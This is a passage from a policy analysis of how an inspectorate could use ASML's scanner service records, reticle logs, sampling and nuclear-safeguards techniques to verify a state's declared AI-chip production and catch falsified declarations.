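ASML would keep its old records, including serial numbers, delivery addresses and the date of each machine's last visit, but these would gradually become less reliable. If 2 percent of the 340 scanners moved to another site each year without ASML's knowledge, about 33 would no longer be at their recorded address after five years, when the House bill would expire. ASML also wouldn't know which scanners had been upgraded, scrapped or taken apart.

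The records could become misleading even before the ban began, because Chinese fabs would have at least five months to stock up on parts. A fab that ordered three laser chambers in a month might be running its scanners harder, or it might be stockpiling chambers.

The act would create some new information by requiring the US government to give Congress a yearly list of the equipment and Chinese fabs that the controls cover. The list would help inspectors check the sites in a declaration, but it would come from one of the parties to a possible agreement, and the committee text would allow part of the underlying review to be secret.

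### How long the scanners would keep working

IO+ writes that yields at Chinese fabs would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. It gives no source or explanation for the figure, so an inspector shouldn't base calculations on it.

A service ban would plausibly degrade China's DUV machines, because lasers and optics wear out and a scanner needs regular calibration to keep its layers aligned. Alignment matters particularly when a fab splits one fine pattern over several passes, because each pass has to fit between the lines of the last. A ban would therefore probably affect AI chips before simpler ones. A scanner too inaccurate for an Ascend processor might still print 28-nanometre chips for years.

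The timing of a service ban's effects is much harder to predict. Many old scanners are still in use, and independent technicians maintain some of them. According to IO+, China's memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Stored machines can also supply parts. Bloomberg's report that scanners soon fail without ASML's parts covered only EUV machines.

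Falling yields also don't mean fewer exposure passes. Suppose a fab has 20 immersion scanners, each making 5,000 passes a day, for a total of 3 million a month. If the fab takes two scanners apart for spares after a ban and the other 18 run 10 percent less, the total falls to 2.43 million. If its technicians keep all 20 running normally, the total stays at 3 million. An inspectorate that knew only how many scanners ASML had delivered couldn't tell these cases apart.

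Critics of the bill think the ban would backfire and expect Chinese companies to take over the work. IO+ cites critics who say chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy their scanners. Hindustan Times quotes Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran, who thinks the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company that could hire ASML's local staff and study the data on the machines. These predictions are more convincing about maintenance than about copying, since ASML's former staff already know how to maintain the machines.

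Aishengna is state-owned, according to CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026). The article also cites a report that China plans to build five DUV scanners of its own in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

If Aishengna took over the servicing, it would presumably keep records of work orders and parts orders much as ASML does. The inspectorate might be able to see those records if China agreed. But they would belong to a company controlled by the state whose declaration the inspectorate was checking, so they could not replace records from an outside supplier.

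### A licence with conditions

Amuse on X imagines the Dutch prime minister offering Washington a deal. The Netherlands would stop servicing the most capable scanners at several advanced Chinese fabs, share intelligence about the users and let Washington verify compliance. In return, the Netherlands could keep licensing service work at some older fabs case by case. The offer has a practical flaw, because ASML's knowledge of the advanced fabs would start to go out of date as soon as its engineers left.

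An inspectorate would be better served by an arrangement in which ASML keeps repairing a scanner as long as the fab shares its wafer counter and service records than by a service ban. The text offered in the House committee might allow this, since it requires a licence for servicing but doesn't require officials to refuse one. The stricter versions would need an exception. China would also have to agree, because of its decrees against foreign sanctions.

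If a service ban came before an agreement, ASML could still prepare for one. On its last permitted visits, it could record each scanner's serial number, software version and total exposures, if the fab consented. An inspector who visited in 2030 could then work out how many exposures the scanner had made since, if nobody had tampered with the counter.

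## Testing a whole declaration and catching false records

An inspector has to test the six lines of the invented fab's declaration together, because a state that changes one figure can usually adjust the others to match. The next table matches each line with the most useful ASML record, assuming the inspectorate has legal access to ASML's records and ASML still services the fab. ASML has published no error rates for these records, so the precision column contains estimates.

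| Line | ASML record | Likely precision | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sites | Delivery addresses and dates of service visits | Exact for a site that ASML's engineers have recently visited | Whether a fab that never calls ASML exists |
| 2. Scanners | Serial numbers, last visits and remote connections | To the single machine for working EUV scanners; within a few percent for DUV | Where retired or privately resold machines are |
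| 3. Running hours | Repair and downtime records; machine status where ASML monitors it | Long stops to within hours; running time only as an upper limit, unless status data are complete | Whether a scanner that was fit to run sat idle |
| 4. Exposure passes | Wafer counts, if ASML receives them; otherwise speed and hours | Nearly exact with a count; 10 percent or worse without one | How many passes were tests or rework |
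| 5. Wafer starts | None directly | About 5 percent off for each pass per wafer that the inspector gets wrong | The true number of passes per wafer |
| 6. Chips | Fragments from joint projects with the fab | Uncertain by a factor of 1.4 from yield alone | Which chips the fab made and how many of them work |

ASML's records are strongest for the top two lines of the declaration, so a state that knew this would probably lie in the other four. The inspectorate still gains something by demanding all six. Baker points out that a detailed declaration forces a dishonest state to tell detailed lies, which are easier to disprove. If Russia reports how many missiles it has at each base, inspectors can refute the report by visiting one base, but to refute a national total they would need counts from many. If the fab must declare passes for each scanner, inspectors can refute the declaration with one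 scanner whose counter doesn't match.

But a fab could falsify its declaration in at least three ways without any line contradicting another.

### Two extra passes per wafer

The fab honestly declares 600,000 EUV passes but claims each wafer takes 22 passes when it takes 20. The fab then appears to make 27,273 wafers instead of 30,000. The missing 2,727 wafers are 9.1 percent of the real output. With 60 dies per wafer and a yield of 50 to 70 percent, they would provide about 82,000 to 115,000 working accelerator dies a month.

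ASML's wafer counts would agree with the declaration, and 22 passes is a believable figure for an advanced process. Someone at ASML might know the real number from a joint project with the fab, but an inspector can't rely on that.

The fab's own log of reticle use would reveal the lie. Normally each EUV pass on a wafer uses a different reticle, so the number of passes made with any one reticle equals the number of wafers. At the invented fab, the log would show about 30,000 passes for each of the 20 reticles. If there were really 22 reticles, it would show 27,273 for each. The inspector would have to combine the passes made with duplicate reticles and allow for rework, but wouldn't need to know the number of passes per wafer.

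To make the log fit its declaration, the fab would have to attribute about 54,500 passes to two reticles that don't exist. As an added check, the inspector should therefore ask to see all 22 reticles. The fab could have two dummies made, so the inspector should also pick a few finished lots and trace how many times each one went through an EUV scanner.

### A running scanner reported as broken

This time the fab admits to owning ten scanners but says one was out of service all month. It declares 540,000 passes and 27,000 wafers. In fact, that scanner ran normally and made another 60,000 passes, enough for 3,000 more wafers.

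The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility. One month of hidden production would yield at least 90,000 good accelerator dies, which could fill more than 5,000 clusters of that size.

ASML's records are most useful for checking a claimed breakdown. A month-long breakdown should produce two pass-down reports a day, several work orders, and shipments of parts to and from the fab. It would also count as an extreme long downtime if the fab's contract uses that measure. If ASML has none of these records, the fab's claim is probably false.

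A whole month of downtime would be unusual even for an immature machine. Cherney's *ASML Unveils Ultra-Efficient EUV Chipmaking Lithography Tools* puts the uptime of ASML's High NA scanners at roughly 80 percent, which means about six days down in a 30-day month.

A cleverer fab would claim that it had switched the scanner off for lack of orders, which would explain an empty service file. But if ASML runs scheduled downloads, a connected scanner that was supposedly off might still send ASML a log every night. The fab could disconnect the scanner first, arguing that an idle machine doesn't need monitoring.

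The simplest added check is to read the scanner's wafer counter at the start and end of the month. Inspectors could also seal the opening where wafers enter. Baker explains that the IAEA uses seals in this way because if nobody has disturbed a container, last month's count of its contents is still correct.

Unannounced visits would help too. If the scanner runs 16 hours a day, an inspector who arrives at a random time has a two-in-three chance of finding it running, and three such visits give about a 96 percent chance of finding it running at least once. These figures assume the fab can't stop the machine while the inspector changes into cleanroom clothes.

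### Accelerators declared as phone processors

A fab could declare its scanners, hours, passes and wafers correctly but report 30,000 wafers of AI accelerators as phone processors. Every scanner count would still agree with the declaration, so ASML's service records would, if anything, make the false declaration look more credible.

An inspector might be able to detect a false declaration from the die size in the job file on the fab's host computer. Comparing a wafer's pattern with the declared chip would provide stronger evidence, and a single wafer is enough if the whole month's output is mislabelled.

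If the fab mislabels only a tenth of its output, the inspector needs more samples. At 25 wafers to a lot, the fab starts 1,200 lots a month, and 120 of them would contain accelerators. A random sample of 29 lots has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those 120. The inspector has to choose the lots from a complete list, or the fab will steer the sample towards lots that really contain phone chips.

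Inspectors could also check a declaration against sales records. A wafer holds about 640 phone processors of 100 square millimetres each. At a yield of 92 percent, 30,000 wafers a month would produce 17.7 million processors, and the state would have to explain where they went. Wasil and colleagues propose using customs data and financial intelligence to trace AI hardware, and the same sources could show that no phone maker had bought these chips.

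This check is much weaker when only some of the wafers are mislabelled. If a tenth of the wafers carry accelerators, about 1.8 million phone processors are missing, and the fab could account for them by claiming a yield of 83 percent.

### Who could alter the records

So far we have assumed that the records are accurate. But the fab handles most scanner data before ASML does. If a scanner at the invented fab counted 66,000 passes, the fab could send ASML a file showing 60,000.

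Gerhardt lists data integrity and authenticity among the key requirements for ASML's remote connection, and Abegglen (2025) promises a security design with "full auditability". These features protect a file from outsiders in transit, but they can't show whether it was accurate when the fab's server collected it.

An article in Disarmament Diplomacy criticises a related mistake in nuclear monitoring, the tendency to take hardware designed to protect nuclear material at home and use it almost unchanged to check compliance with treaties. Its examples are two seals that the IAEA adopted from the United States. A domestic guard can usually assume that the owner wants the material protected, but a treaty inspector has to suspect the owner. The secureWISE network likewise suits a fab and a toolmaker who both want the scanner to run.

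ASML could falsify records too. It might leave out a scanner to protect a customer, or describe a suspicious gap in the data as a network fault. The Dutch government could press ASML to withhold files during a trade dispute. In the dispute over whether an EUV scanner had reached China, the company under suspicion also supplied the scanner count.

As an inexpensive safeguard, ASML could give the inspectorate a digital fingerprint of its records every month. This is a short code calculated from the files, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. The inspectorate couldn't read the records from the code, but if it later obtained them, it could tell whether ASML had changed them since. The fingerprint wouldn't help with anything ASML had never entered, so the inspectorate would need evidence from someone else for that.

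### How nuclear inspectors share equipment with an operator

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. According to *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, a European research paper, they normally rely on measurements fully independent of the plant operator's. But separate instruments can be expensive and awkward to install in large automated plants, so the IAEA sometimes shares the operator's instruments.

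*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009), a presentation from the US laboratory Sandia and the IAEA, sets strict conditions for this. The sensors and cables go inside enclosures that reveal tampering, which the operator can't open without an IAEA inspector present. The IAEA approves and installs every software update. The equipment also has to authenticate its data before an adversary can reach it, by attaching cryptographic proof of which sensor took each reading, when, and that nobody has changed it since.

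Tolk and Zendel assume the adversary is a state that knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys. It can probably also obtain a copy of the equipment to practise on, and a state with ten EUV scanners already has copies.

Tolk and Zendel would let the IAEA use data from an operator's untrusted equipment, but mainly to check whether it is consistent with other evidence. By that standard, an inspectorate should treat ASML's current records as supporting evidence. It can use them as a reason to doubt a declaration, but shouldn't confirm a declaration based on them alone.

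#### A box that copies the signal

A more promising model for scanners is a small device that Sandia developed with European nuclear inspectors. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, describe how it works:

1. The device sits on the cable between the operator's instrument and the operator's computer, as close to the sensor as possible.
2. It copies every byte that passes in either direction, without being able to send anything back into the plant.
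3. It adds the time, its own identity number and a packet number, then signs and encrypts the copy.
4. It sends the copy to the inspectors' computer. If the device loses power, the operator's own signal continues as before.

After the prototypes passed their laboratory tests, inspectors tried them at Springfields, a nuclear fuel plant in the United Kingdom, on the barcode reader and scale that the plant uses for uranium cylinders. Thomas and Hymel (2016), in *AS41*, report that the trial ended in November 2015 and call the device a valuable complement to independent instruments.

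An inspector can learn little from a single weight without knowing whether the cylinder is full or which way it is moving. But Thomas and colleagues expected that inspectors could work out how long each cylinder stayed and how much uranium the plant processed as the same barcodes reappeared. On a scanner, a copy of the wafer-loading signal would give the number of passes. If the signal also carried lot numbers, inspectors could see how often each lot came back, which would disprove the claim of 22 passes per wafer.

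In the trial, the scale's terminal sent a reading only when the plant's system requested one, so an operator could presumably weigh a cylinder without the inspectors knowing. A version of the device for scanners should therefore monitor a signal that the machine can't run without, such as the one that confirms a wafer is in position. The device is also passive, so on a modern network it can't request a lost message again. If each message carried a running total, the next one to arrive would make up for the loss.

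#### What would be harder on a scanner

Sealing a whole scanner would be impractical, because ASML's engineers have to open it for repairs at any hour. If a repair had to wait six hours for an inspector, the fab would lose more than €430,000 at the 2014 downtime cost of €72,000 an hour. The inspectorate could seal just the part that counts wafers and let the engineers work on the rest.

Retrofitting would be another obstacle. Tolk and Zendel warn that adding authentication to a finished design has proved expensive and may be impossible. The IAEA began working with the operator of Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant in the late 1980s, while engineers were still designing it. ASML could build a signed wafer counter into a future model more easily than into the hundreds of scanners already running.

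For existing machines, a separate sensor at the wafer entrance would be simpler. It would count wafers going in without connecting to the scanner's computer or revealing anything about the recipe. The IAEA already uses unattended item counters in some nuclear plants, according to Baker.

Secrecy would also limit what inspectors could copy. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) identifies a plant that seals spent nuclear fuel into canisters as a promising place to share equipment, partly because its data on weights and movements are unlikely to be sensitive. Chipmakers regard the equivalent data as a trade secret, so they would probably accept a count of wafers more readily than a copy of everything the scanner sends.

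An AI inspectorate could easily adopt one rule from nuclear inspections. Tolk and Zendel say that inspectors shouldn't share measurements until the operator has made a declaration, because the operator could adjust the declaration to exploit measurement errors. A fab can always see its own scanner data, but it needn't know what ASML has sent the inspectorate or how accurately the inspectorate can check its declaration. If the invented fab learned that discrepancies below 5 percent went unnoticed, it could hide almost 1,500 wafers every month.

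### Other evidence, ranked by what it adds

An inspectorate with a limited budget would have to choose among several further checks. The ranking below is a judgement about how much each would add to ASML's records.

1. **On-site counts.** Inspectors who read serial numbers and wafer counters themselves, and choose their own lots to sample, depend much less on ASML or on the fab's server. They could catch all three false declarations, though they would need to enter the cleanroom often and at short notice.

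2. **Reticle inventories.** These bear on both the number of passes per wafer and the identity of the product, the two things that ASML's service records reveal least about. The invented fab's product needs only 20 EUV reticles, apart from duplicates, so the inventory would be short. A fab that makes its own reticles could keep some off the list.

3. **Other toolmakers' records.** Before each exposure, a machine called a track coats the wafer with resist, and afterwards it develops the pattern. It usually stands next to the scanner and handles the same wafers, so its count should match the scanner's. Tokyo Electron of Japan makes most of these machines, which gives the inspectorate a check on ASML as well as on the fab.

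4. **Purchases of wafers and photoresist.** A fab that declares 27,273 wafer starts but regularly buys 32,000 blank wafers has some explaining to do, although test wafers and stockpiling could account for part of the gap. Photoresist is easier to fudge. Suppose each EUV pass uses two millilitres, so that 600,000 passes need 1,200 litres. A fab could make 660,000 passes with the same amount by cutting the dose of liquid to 1.8 millilitres.

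5. **Power use.** Electricity readings for a whole fab are too coarse to reveal a 10 percent lie. Suppose the invented fab draws 150 megawatts, and each scanner draws 0.3 megawatts more when exposing than when waiting. Running all ten for an extra 96 minutes a day, enough for 60,000 passes, would raise the fab's average consumption by about 0.13 percent. A meter on a single scanner would be more useful, because it could show that a machine was running when the fab said it was switched off.

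Other toolmakers' records are less independent than they look if the data come over secureWISE. Abegglen promotes it as a way to replace more than 100 separate connections with one, so a fab that tampered with the data there could alter several toolmakers' records at once. The inspectorate should collect at least some track counts directly from the machines.

Purchases are most revealing when the buyer's explanation doesn't fit the paperwork. Baker cites an IAEA investigation into a suspected secret reactor in Syria. The Syrian authorities said they had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. They also stopped the deliveries after the suspected reactor building was destroyed. An order for photoresist would rarely look as suspicious, but a supplier's invoice that contradicted a fab's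 declaration would deserve the same attention.

People can also contradict records that a fab has made consistent. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be useful for checking claims about chip production. Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. They also warn that a determined state could stop employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial remedy. An inspector who doubted that the tenth scanner had been broken all month could interview operators from each shift separately and ask when they had last loaded a wafer into it.
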